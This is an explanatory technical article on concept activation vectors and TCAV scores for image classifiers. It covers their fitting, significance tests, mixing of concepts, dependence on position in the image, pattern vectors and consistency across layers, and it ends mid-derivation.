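# Why concept activation vectors disagree across layers, mix concepts and depend on image position

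## What a concept activation vector is and how it is scored

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in the internal numbers of a neural network that researchers use to represent a human concept such as "striped" or "red". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a score called TCAV (testing with CAVs), which measures how a network's output for one class, say "zebra", responds to the concept. Saliency maps, the most popular way to explain image classifiers at the time, highlight the pixels with the most influence on the output. They don't show whether the stripes, the colour or the outline at that spot made the difference, and CAVs are meant to fill that gap. An analyst needs only some example images of the concept and does not have to retrain the network.

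Researchers have since applied CAVs to classifiers for skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue slides, where a wrong explanation could do harm. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three properties of CAVs that can make such explanations misleading. CAVs from different layers are not equivalent, a CAV labelled with one concept can also represent others, and a CAV can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

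### Layers and activations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one number per class. It predicts the class with the highest number. The classifier computes these numbers through a chain of layers. A typical layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear rule to them and passes on the results. A common rule, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier's outputs are mostly right, and the weights then stay fixed. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one particular input, so they change from picture to picture.

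Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning they run the same small detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the activations of one such layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel, meaning which detector is running. Detectors in early layers respond to things like edges, while those in later layers respond to shapes and object parts. For example, GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, has several channels for floppy ears.

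A linear classifier takes a list of numbers as input, so Kim and colleagues first flatten the height by width by channel block into one long vector. A block 14 positions high, 14 wide and 512 channels deep becomes a vector of 100,352 numbers. Each detector has a separate entry for each position, so a floppy-ear detector's response in the top left corner and its response in the bottom right corner are different coordinates, and no later step links them.

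### Fitting the vector

The analyst first collects a probe set of positive images, which show the concept (photographs of striped things, for instance), and negative images, which are usually random. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues got a usable vector for "arms" from 30 pictures found with a search engine. *TCAV Image*, a worked example from the open-source interpretability library Captum, uses 120 striped textures as the positive set and 120 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in each negative set. The negatives can also show rival concepts. If the negatives for a "striped" vector show dots and meshes, the vector represents stripes as opposed to dots and meshes.

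Next the analyst runs every probe image through the network, stops at one chosen layer and records the activations. Each image is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has activations. A linear classifier then separates the positive points from the negative ones with a flat boundary. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, a procedure that finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups and charges a penalty for points inside the gap or on the wrong side. (Other ways of fitting exist, and the choice matters.) For an activation vector $a$, the classifier's rule is

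$$a \cdot v + b > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{concept}, \qquad a \cdot v + b \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no concept},$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. The vector $v$ stands at right angles to the boundary (it is the boundary's "normal") and points to the concept's side. That vector is the CAV.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the fit gave $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $b = -1$. An image of a striped cushion with activations $(2, 1)$ scores $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 - 1 = 1.2$, so it is on the concept side. A random street scene with activations $(0.5, 0.5)$ scores $-0.3$, so it is on the other side.

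Real activations rarely separate this cleanly. Nicolson and colleagues say these classifiers are usually 80 to 95% accurate, and in their main experiments they used only vectors with at least 90% accuracy on held-out images. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *$\alpha$-TCAV*, distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether its prediction uses the concept. Accuracy measures only whether the concept is encoded. A layer can encode stripes without that information affecting any output, so the method needs a second step.

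### From the vector to a score

The second step is to ask what would happen to the output for a class if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the CAV. Write $g_l(x)$ for the activations of input $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the output for class $k$. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists, for each activation, how fast the class output rises when that activation rises. The directional derivative is the dot product of the gradient with the CAV:

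$$S_{c,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(g_l(x)\big) \cdot v_{c,l}.$$

A positive value means that a small step towards the concept $c$ raises the output for the class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the value is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{c,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ of class } k \text{ with } S_{c,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}.$$

This example uses four zebra photographs and the two-activation layer from before. The gradients in the table are invented. They differ between photographs because the later layers are non-linear.

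| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" output | $S$ with $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ | $S$ with $v' = (0.6, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.75** | **0.50** |

For the first photograph, a step of length 0.01 along $v$ raises the two activations by 0.008 and 0.006, and the zebra output by $2 \times 0.008 + 1 \times 0.006 = 0.022$, which is 0.01 times the directional derivative of 2.2. Three of the four values in the third column are positive, so the score is 0.75. Only the sign of each value affects the score, so photograph 2, with a value of 0.2, counts as much as photograph 1. Kim and colleagues chose to use only the sign for ease of interpretation and noted that one could use the magnitudes instead.

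On real zebras the numbers can be much more emphatic. Captum's example scores "striped" on 50 zebra photographs in three layers of GoogLeNet, each time with two different random negative sets, and every score is 0.98 or 1.0. (The example uses gradients averaged along a path of inputs, where Kim and colleagues take the gradient at the image itself.)

A score of exactly 0 or 1 can result from the choice of layer. If no non-linear step follows the chosen layer, the gradient depends only on the network's weights and is the same for every image. For any given concept, the directional derivative is then also the same for every image, so the score is either 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave out the last convolutional layer of their networks for this reason.

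### Random negatives, the null score and the significance test

The last column of the table uses a vector $v'$ about 16 degrees from $v$. Another batch of random negative images could plausibly produce a difference of this size. The value for photograph 2 changes sign, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.50, which changes the interpretation from "stripes help" to "no consistent effect". The drop is exaggerated because there are only four photographs, but Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a similar change can occur in practice, with the same network and concept scoring 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

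Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random negative images, and they found the same rate in experiments on images, text and tabular data. But the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to images whose directional derivative is at or very near zero. For these images, the derivative's sign remains almost equally likely to be positive or negative, however precisely one estimates the vector.

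The usual procedure keeps the positive set fixed, fits many CAVs against different random negative sets and averages their scores. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the mean falls as $1/s$. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs per concept by default, which by that rule reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about five and a half. Schnoor and colleagues agree about the problem but propose a different solution. They would use all the images to fit one precise vector and replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, in which a derivative near zero counts as about one half. Under their statistical model, this can reproduce the multi-run average with roughly a third less variance. They proposed this in 2026, and the studies of layers, mixed concepts and image position use the older procedure.

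Many runs are also necessary because any two sets of images yield a vector. A classifier will find some boundary even between two random sets, and the normal to that boundary has a TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues fit "random CAVs" to pairs of random sets and call the mean of their TCAV scores the null score. Each layer has its own null score, usually very close to 0.5. A concept raises the class output if its score is above the null score and lowers it if its score is below.

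A significance test checks whether the gap is larger than expected by chance. Kim and colleagues typically ran 500 fits and used a t-test, a standard comparison of means, to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. In one case, the test rejected a misleadingly high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of the random CAVs using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and call a concept significant when the p-value is below 0.01.

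These tests may be unreliable. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark", and found that TCAV with its t-test declared the concept significant in every layer they tried. They attribute this to the t-test underestimating how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. They propose a permutation test instead, which shuffles the concept labels among the probe images, refits the vector, and counts how often a shuffled vector scores at least as far from neutral as the real one. For the shark pair, changing only the test cut the false alarms from 100% to 60%. Also replacing the gradient with an actual step along the vector cut them to 13%, and then correcting for multiple tests cut them to 0%. Some of those alarms may have been genuine, because nobody knows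 for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it classifies sharks. Still, I would not put much weight on a "significant" result when the TCAV score is close to the null.

### Elements, a dataset with known answers

Checking an explanation requires knowing what the network relies on, and we generally don't know this for a network trained on photographs. This problem affects the shark example and nearly all other work on explanations. Zebras, for instance, have stripes, but they also have manes and four legs and tend to stand on grass, so a network could classify them accurately from any mixture of these.

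Kim and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with one-word captions, varying how often the captions were wrong for each network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure roughly how much each relied on the image, and the TCAV scores closely tracked the results. The test covered only two very coarse concepts, "image" and "caption".

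Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each image is 256 by 256 pixels and contains four objects. In the standard version, each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus or cross) and one of three textures (solid, spots or diagonal stripes). Size, brightness and position also vary. The dataset has 153 classes, one for every combination of two or three of the colour, shape and texture concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". Each image belongs to many classes at once, since a single striped red square already puts it in four.

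The network is small, with six convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU, then an averaging step and a final linear layer that gives the class outputs. The standard version reached 99.98% accuracy on pictures it had not trained on.

That accuracy supplies the ground truth. Each combination is its own class, so the network can't get near-perfect results by detecting stripes alone, since the stripes may belong to a square instead of a triangle. A network that classifies almost every picture correctly must respond to both stripes and triangles, and red is irrelevant to the class "striped triangles". For that class, TCAV should therefore give high scores to "stripes" and "triangle" and low or insignificant scores to everything else. A high score for "red" would be an error in the explanation.

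This ground truth specifies which concepts affect the output, but not how the middle layers represent them. In the probe sets, each positive image for "red" contains four red objects of various shapes and textures, while the negatives are ordinary images from the dataset. If colours are equally likely, about half of the negatives also contain something red, so the classifier learns to separate images where every object is red from images with a mixture of colours, rather than images with red from images without it.

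### What "the model uses stripes" takes for granted

A reader who sees that "striped" scores 0.98 for zebras will probably conclude that the model uses stripes, which requires three assumptions about the vector. The first is that it represents the same thing at every layer, because the score comes from one layer and the conclusion is about the whole model. The second is that it represents only stripes, although its only connection to the word is the label someone gave to a folder of positive images. The third is that it represents stripes anywhere in the image, even though flattening gave each position its own coordinates. Nicolson and colleagues turned each assumption into a null hypothesis and tried to reject it.

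## Four views of what a concept vector shows

Researchers disagree about what follows if these assumptions fail. Some regard a CAV as an approximation that is good enough for its purpose. Others keep the method but check each vector before they trust its score. A third group blames the linear classifier and computes the vector another way. A fourth doubts that a single direction, fitted for one concept at a time, can represent a concept. These positions overlap, since an analyst can change how the vector is fitted and still check the result.

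### A first approximation

Kim and colleagues wrote that any translation from activations to human concepts may fail for some inputs and can't cover every concept. They offered TCAV to analysts as one useful technique among others, so the fair test is whether its results are right often enough to help.

They first checked that the vectors matched their labels. They sorted pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and a vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The three striped pictures closest to a "CEO" vector were pinstripes, and the three necktie pictures closest to a "model women" vector all showed women wearing ties. They also started from a random image and changed its pixels step by step to push the activations further along a vector. The resulting patterns for "knitted",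 "corgi" and "Siberian husky" resembled those concepts.

The scores also mostly matched common sense. Red mattered for "fire engine" and huskies for "dogsled". The concept "female" mattered for "apron", which suggested a bias in the network.

Their best case is probably a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the team wanted to make the network give those aneurysms less weight.

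Saliency maps, the main alternative, did badly in comparison. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps from their networks trained on captioned pictures, and asked how much the picture and the caption each mattered. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

They used the classifier's accuracy at each layer to estimate roughly where the network learns a concept. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. They wrote that scores from layers near the output represent a more direct influence on the prediction. They also observed that texture affected "zebra" in earlier layers, whereas a concept for race affected "ping-pong ball" more strongly towards the output. These claims don't require two layers to give the same score, and a difference between layers may even be informative.

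Kim and colleagues took a similar view of overlap between concepts. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, which they called natural and expected. To tell such concepts apart, they suggested using one as the negative set for the other.

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) still treat the linearity of concepts as useful, but only as "a first-order approximation". *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* studies why a network treats two images as similar. Their method removes one concept direction at a time from an image's activations and records how much the similarity changes. From 1,500 such changes per image pair, a linear regression predicted the cosine similarity of new pairs with an $R^2$ of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Three rival methods reached 0.73 to 0.88. This supports directions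 in general more than CAVs fitted to labelled examples, because the directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Most of the evidence for this view shows that a vector responds to its concept, and much less shows that it responds only to that concept. For example, the pinstripes support the "CEO" label only because the vector also represents suits. Kim and colleagues suggested using sorting to find such biases in the example images.

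### Real properties that call for checks

Nicolson and colleagues accept much of this. They use CAVs themselves and do not claim that the three properties are surprising. Later layers hold more complex representations than earlier ones, so CAVs from different layers probably capture different aspects of a concept. Some concepts often occur together, like blue and the sky, and a network may well learn the connection. In a convolutional network, each position in a layer receives input from a different region of the image.

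They object that readers of a score take the three assumptions for granted. The conclusion can then be wrong even if the analyst followed the standard procedure correctly, including the significance test.

Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting vectors at several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether the similarities make sense, and drawing a heat map of the spatial norm. The spatial norm is the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each image position. They also reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and on well-known image datasets. They list six that could have benefited from examining layer consistency, nine from examining entanglement and eight from examining spatial dependence.

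The properties can also be useful. Someone can fit one vector for stripes on the left of an image and another for stripes on the right, then compare the scores to see whether the network treats them alike.

Checking is difficult because the analyst needs to know what to expect. If the vectors for "blue" and "sky" are similar, that alone doesn't show whether the network has linked the two concepts or the probe images for "blue" contained a lot of sky. A failed check also doesn't supply a better vector.

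### A fault in the fitting

In *Navigating Neural Space* (2025, first posted in 2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues offer a better vector. They accept that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, but argue that a linear classifier generally finds a different one, because the best way to separate two groups of images involves activations unrelated to the concept. They take this argument from brain imaging, where researchers made it about classifier weights in 2014.

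Suppose two microphones stand in a room with a humming fridge. The first records a voice and the hum, and the second records only the hum. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves only the voice, so a good voice detector has a weight of +1 on the first microphone and −1 on the second. The negative weight is there only to cancel the hum, and doesn't mean that speech makes the second microphone quieter.

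The same happens with activations. Take a layer with two of them, where adding the concept raises the first by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so the difference between the group means is $d = (1, 0)$. Both activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. This noise has a variance of 1 in each, and the two noises tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

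A classifier can score each image by $a_1 + w_2 a_2$. The average gap between the groups is 1 whatever $w_2$ is, because the concept doesn't affect $a_2$. The variance of the noise in the score is $1 + 1.6\,w_2 + w_2^2$, which is smallest at $w_2 = -0.8$. The standard formula for the best linear separator of two normally distributed groups gives the same answer:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d = \frac{1}{0.36}\,(1, -0.8).$$

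The table compares the two vectors for normal noise and groups of equal size. The last row uses a class output with gradient $(0.5, 1)$.

| | Difference of means $(1, 0)$ | Classifier weights $(1, -0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the groups | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 0.6 |
| Share of images on the correct side | 69% | 80% |
| Angle to the concept's actual effect | 0° | 39° |
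| Gradient · vector | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The classifier weights are better for detecting whether an image shows the concept, but they point 39 degrees away from the change that the concept causes, which is enough to reverse the sign of the directional derivative. If every image of the class had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 1 with one vector and 0 with the other.

Pahde and colleagues proved a more general version. They let the noise consist of a background with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, plus extra noise along a line in the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. The weights with the least noise are then proportional to

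$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right).$$

The second entry is zero only if the extra noise is parallel to the concept or at right angles to it. The example above corresponds to $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$, apart from the overall size of the noise. They also proved that logistic regression favours such low-noise vectors, and so does a support vector machine that allows no errors, once the sample is large enough. In practice the tilt also depends on the settings. For example, a heavy penalty on large weights pulls the fit back towards the difference of means.

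Differences in scale cause a second problem. Suppose the concept's effect on two activations is $(1, 1)$ and their noise is equal and independent, so the classifier's weights also point along $(1, 1)$. Now multiply the first activation by 10. The concept's effect becomes $(10, 1)$, but an unpenalised logistic regression compensates by shrinking the first weight, so its weights become $(0.1, 1)$. The two vectors are 79 degrees apart. Rescaling the activations before fitting helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip this step.

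Their alternative is the pattern vector. Where a classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, the pattern vector comes from predicting each activation from the label. With $t = 1$ for images that show the concept and $t = 0$ for the rest, the solution is the covariance between activations and labels divided by the variance of the labels, which simplifies to the difference of the group means:

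$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)} = \bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}.$$

Noise that is unrelated to the label has no effect on this vector on average, and there are no settings to tune.

### Which vector a sensitivity test needs

TCAV measures what would happen to the output if the activations moved as they do when the concept appears. The difference of means is better for this purpose, and the sign of +0.5 in the table is correct. Classifier weights are still better for detecting whether a concept is present, as Pahde and colleagues note. They give the example of models that first score an image on a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores.

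This answer depends on the probe set. The difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of images, so if the striped images also show more grass, the vector includes grass. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, prefer pattern vectors when activations are noisy, but warn that this problem arises when they want a vector for a misleading cue, such as a watermark that is more common in one class. If the probe images come from several classes, the pattern vector mixes the watermark with the real features of that class, so they take all the images from a single class.

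### Results for pattern vectors

Pahde and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated activations. They built a linear model that ignores a concept, so the directional derivative should be zero. It was zero at every noise angle with the pattern vector, but changed with the angle when they used the support vector machine's vector. In a test with 1,024 dimensions and 100 additional distracting signals, the pattern vector again stayed close to the true direction, while the support vector machine's vector did not.

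To get a known concept direction in real networks, they made pairs of images that differ only in the concept and treated the difference between the two sets of activations as the true direction. The pairs came from skin photographs with or without a printed timestamp, hand X-rays with or without extra brightness, and FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. On all three datasets, pattern vectors were closer to the true direction than classifier weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image-recognition network. The classifier weights separated the images better, as the theory predicts.

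This test favours pattern vectors almost by design, because the average of the differences between paired images equals the difference between the averages of the two sets, which is the pattern vector. Its definition of ground truth is still reasonable, since TCAV is meant to imitate adding the concept to the picture.

Pahde and colleagues next ran TCAV on FunnyBirds. Each of its 10 classes had one defining part, such as a particular beak, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network has to use the defining part. They measured how far the TCAV score was from the neutral value of 0.5. Pattern vectors reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but classifier weights did not. On ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. The measure ignores the sign, so a vector that pointed the wrong way for every image would also reach the maximum.

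The most convincing test doesn't require defining the true direction. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to rely on a shortcut by adding the timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures, or extra brightness to 20% of the X-rays from one age group. They then retrained each network with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along a CAV for the shortcut, which discourages the network from responding to that direction. If the vector is accurate, the retrained network should classify well even when every test image contains the shortcut. The table gives the accuracy on such images. "Best classifier" is the highest result among four kinds of linear classifier.

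| Network | Timestamp: uncorrected | Best classifier | Pattern | Brightness: uncorrected | Best classifier | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 69% | 71% | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% | 38% | 62% | 61% |

The gain was very large for the timestamp on VGG16 and mostly small elsewhere. It was practically zero on the vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. It was also small for a real artefact, the sticking plasters in some of the skin photographs. With plasters pasted into the test images, VGG16's accuracy was 79% after correction with the pattern vector and 78% with the best classifier. The uncorrected network already reached 75%, so the plasters had done little harm.

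So the classifier can be a serious source of error, but how serious depends on the network and the concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference of means to build concept vectors from automatically segmented parts of images, and cites a 2019 study that found this method more robust than a support vector machine.

### Doubts about single directions

A better estimate of a direction helps only if the network represents the concept as a direction. Suppose that images with a concept form two clusters of equal size, at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and images without it lie around $(0, 0)$. No flat boundary separates the images with the concept from those without it, and the difference of means is zero. A network could still use the concept, because later layers can combine activations non-linearly. For this reason, Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed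 in 2022 to represent a concept as a region of activation space. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that researchers compare the merits of such regions and vectors. Other groups have proposed non-linear concepts.

Fitting one concept at a time is a separate weakness. The classifier used to fit a vector for "red" has no information about triangles, so nothing in the procedure keeps that vector separate from the one for "triangle". Methods that fit many concepts together could in principle divide the activations among those concepts. In 2020, Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin went further and changed how the network was trained to make its concepts less correlated.

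Roberts and colleagues use linear directions themselves, but they acknowledge that recent work has questioned whether such directions can reconstruct a network's activations, and that their own concepts may miss abstract or relational similarities, such as how objects in a scene relate to each other.

### Where the views conflict

The views differ on whether layers should agree. If each layer processes a concept differently, a different score at each layer is a correct measurement, and it is a mistake to report one of them as a fact about the model. If the classifier is at fault, some of the difference between layers is error, because noise varies by layer and tilts each vector by a different amount. In that case, pattern vectors should agree better across layers than classifier vectors do.

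The views also differ on why concepts get mixed. The cause can be the probe images, as with CEOs in suits. It can be the network, if red and triangles always occurred together in training and the network never learned to distinguish them. Or it can be the classifier, which may give weight to another concept's detector just to cancel noise. Better probe images would help in the first case and a different fitting method in the last, but neither would separate concepts that the network doesn't distinguish.

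Dependence on location raises a similar problem. Since flattening keeps positions separate, a vector can favour one side of the image because the concept appeared there more often in the probe images. That preference would be little evidence of how the network makes its predictions. But the network's output may also depend on whether stripes are on the left or the right, and a vector that ignored position would miss this. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to move the concept in the probe images while keeping the network fixed, and test whether the class output also depends on position.

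## Whether vectors from different layers can have the same effect

Two layers of a network often have different numbers of activations, which rules out comparing their CAVs entry by entry. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the vectors' effects. They add one vector at the earlier layer, run the network forward to the later layer, and check whether adding the other vector there gives the same activations.

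### The definition and the theorem

Let $a$ be an image's activations at the earlier layer, and let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers, so that $f(a)$ is the same image's activations at the later layer. A vector $u$ at the earlier layer and a vector $v$ at the later layer are consistent if

$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v \quad \text{for every input.}$$

The activations $a$ differ from image to image, but $u$ and $v$ have to stay the same. If the equation holds, all later layers receive the same input whichever vector is added, so the two additions change every class output by the same amount.

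Nicolson and colleagues prove that only an unusual kind of $f$ allows this. They rewrite the definition as $v = f(a+u) - f(a)$. Since $v$ is constant, the right-hand side can't change when $a$ does. Its derivative is therefore zero, which means that

$$f'(a + u) = f'(a).$$

So the derivative of $f$ repeats each time the activations move by $u$. Nicolson and colleagues split this derivative into its average, a matrix $M$, and a repeating part that averages to zero. Integrating both parts gives

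$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b, \qquad \text{with } g(a + u) = g(a),$$

where $b$ is a constant and $g$ is a periodic function with period $u$. Putting this back into the definition cancels $g$ and $b$ and leaves $v = Mu$. A CAV is a direction and can't have length zero, so $Mu$ must not be zero. This rules out a function that is only periodic, because such a function is back at its old value after a step of $u$.

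The proof assumes that $f$ has a derivative everywhere, but a ReLU has none at zero. A shorter argument works without derivatives. Let $M$ be any matrix with $Mu = v$, and let $g(a) = f(a) - Ma$. Then $g(a+u) = f(a) + v - Ma - v = g(a)$, so $g$ repeats with period $u$.

For a linear layer, $f(a) = Ma + b$, every input vector $u$ has exactly one output vector with the same effect. Adding $u$ to the input adds $Mu$ to the output, whatever the image, so that vector is $Mu$.

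The periodic case has less practical importance. With a single activation and $f(a) = 3a + \sin(2\pi a)$, a step of $u = 1$ raises the output by exactly 3 from any starting point. But a step of 0.5 raises it by 1.5 from $a = 0$ and lowers it by 0.5 from $a = 0.25$. A CAV has no natural length, so consistency that depends on one exact step size is of little use. If the equation has to hold for steps of every size, a continuous $g$ must be constant in the direction of $u$, and $f$ must be a straight line in that direction. Nicolson and colleagues also think a network is unlikely to learn a periodic function whose period matches a CAV.

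The theorem restricts $f$ only in the direction of $u$, so $f$ can still be non-linear in other directions. For example, $f(a_1, a_2) = (a_1, \text{ReLU}(a_2))$ is non-linear, but adding $(1, 0)$ to its input always adds $(1, 0)$ to its output. A network with many non-linear steps can therefore have consistent vectors for a concept, provided that those steps don't affect the concept's direction.

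Even when a consistent partner exists, a classifier may not find it. Multiplying one activation by 10 is a linear layer, yet in the earlier example the vector fitted after the multiplication was 79 degrees from the one carried through it. Pattern vectors don't have this problem in a linear layer, because the difference between the group means is carried forward exactly:

$$\overline{f(a^+)} - \overline{f(a^-)} = M\,(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-).$$

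### A ReLU and a sigmoid

Most layers in an image classifier include a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The table shows the result of adding $u = 1$ to three possible values of one activation just before a ReLU.

| Activation $a$ | ReLU$(a)$ | ReLU$(a+1)$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single $v$ equals 1, 0.5 and 0, so no $v$ is consistent with $u$. Making $u$ smaller doesn't fix this. With $u = 0.01$, the changes are 0.01, 0 and 0, because the result still depends on whether the image had already switched the detector on. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that no vectors are consistent across a ReLU if the activations before it can take any value. In a trained network, the range of these activations may be limited. If an activation is positive for every real image, the ReLU acts as a linear function on it, and a vector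 that is nonzero only in such activations passes through unchanged.

The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, is even more restrictive. Raising its input from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.23, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. Nicolson and colleagues show that the change in output depends on the starting input unless both vectors are zero.

### Measuring the inconsistency

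An exact equation could fail by a little or by a lot, so Nicolson and colleagues also measure the gap. Their consistency error is the distance between the two sides of the definition:

$$\epsilon = \lVert f(a + u) - (f(a) + v) \rVert.$$

A large addition could push the activations to values that no image produces. To avoid this, they rescale both vectors so that each has 0.01 times the average length of the activation vectors in its layer. They keep $u$ fixed as an ordinary CAV and try five kinds of $v$:

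- **Concept CAV:** an ordinary CAV for the same concept, fitted at the later layer.
- **Optimised CAV:** a vector that starts as a concept CAV and that gradient descent then adjusts to make the error as small as possible.
- **Projected CAV:** the vector $f(u)$, which results from feeding $u$ itself through the intervening layers.
- **Random CAV:** a vector fitted to separate two sets of random images.
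- **Random direction:** a vector with randomly drawn entries.

The main experiment uses the concept "striped" in the penultimate convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. The optimised vectors had the lowest error, but it was above zero. The ordinary "striped" vectors had a higher error, and random CAVs had the highest. The optimisation reached almost the same error from different starting CAVs, so gradient descent probably found the true minimum.

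For any one image, the change that $u$ causes in that image is a perfect $v$. The optimised vector is shared by all images, so its error measures how much the change varies between them. In the ReLU table, the best compromise is $v = 0.5$, which is off by 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The remaining gap between the optimised vector and the ordinary CAV arises because the classifier at the later layer gives a direction other than the best available one. Some of this gap may be the tilt that Pahde and colleagues describe, since these CAVs are classifier-weight vectors.

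The projected vectors also had an error above zero, but I think this is weaker evidence against consistent vectors. Feeding $u$ through the network treats it as the full activations of some image. In a linear layer with an offset, this gives $Mu + b$, but the vector with the same effect as $u$ is $Mu$. The error can therefore be above zero even where consistent vectors exist.

Nicolson and colleagues checked whether the later vector was just the wrong length. They held the size of $u$ at 0.01 and varied the size of $v$ from 0 to 0.02. Some lengths gave a lower error than 0.01 did, but not much lower. They also measured the error for "lined" and "dotted" in ResNet-50, and for colours, shapes and textures in the small network trained on Elements. For "striped", the error fell from block to block through the third stage of ResNet-50 and rose at the start of the fourth. Ranking the layers by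 error gave roughly the same order for the different kinds of vector, so much of the variation between layers probably comes from the network's computation between them rather than from the method used to obtain the vector.

The network has many ReLUs, so an error of exactly zero was unlikely, and the ranking of the errors is more informative. Ordinary CAVs for the same concept at two layers have something in common, since their error is lower than that of random vectors, but they are not as close as two vectors in those layers could be.

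### What "car" looks like at different layers

Nicolson and colleagues argue that CAVs at different layers capture different aspects of a concept. To support this, they turn random noise into pictures that fit each vector, much as Kim and colleagues did for "corgi". For "car" in ResNet-50, the pictures for earlier layers contain many square, box-like objects but nothing recognisable as a car. Those for later layers show whole sections of cars.

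This fits their explanation, but the pictures also depend on the layer. If an early layer contains only detectors for corners and simple shapes, no direction in it can produce a picture of a car. Boxes may be the closest it can get, and adding a vector for boxes there might still have nearly the same effect on the output as adding a vector for cars in a later layer. The pictures can't be used to check this, because they show which images fit a vector, not how adding it changes the class output.

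### What matching TCAV scores require

The definition requires exact equality across all activations and all inputs. TCAV's test is much less strict because it takes an infinitely small step, uses only images of one class, and records only whether the class output rises.

The chain rule, which gives the derivative of one function applied after another, relates the two layers. Write $J$ for the Jacobian of $f$ at the image's activations, a table of how fast each later activation rises with each earlier one. If $h$ is the part of the network from the later layer to the class output, then

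$$\underbrace{\nabla (h \circ f)(a) \cdot u}_{\text{derivative at the earlier layer}} = \nabla h\big(f(a)\big) \cdot (Ju), \qquad \underbrace{\nabla h\big(f(a)\big) \cdot v}_{\text{derivative at the later layer}}.$$

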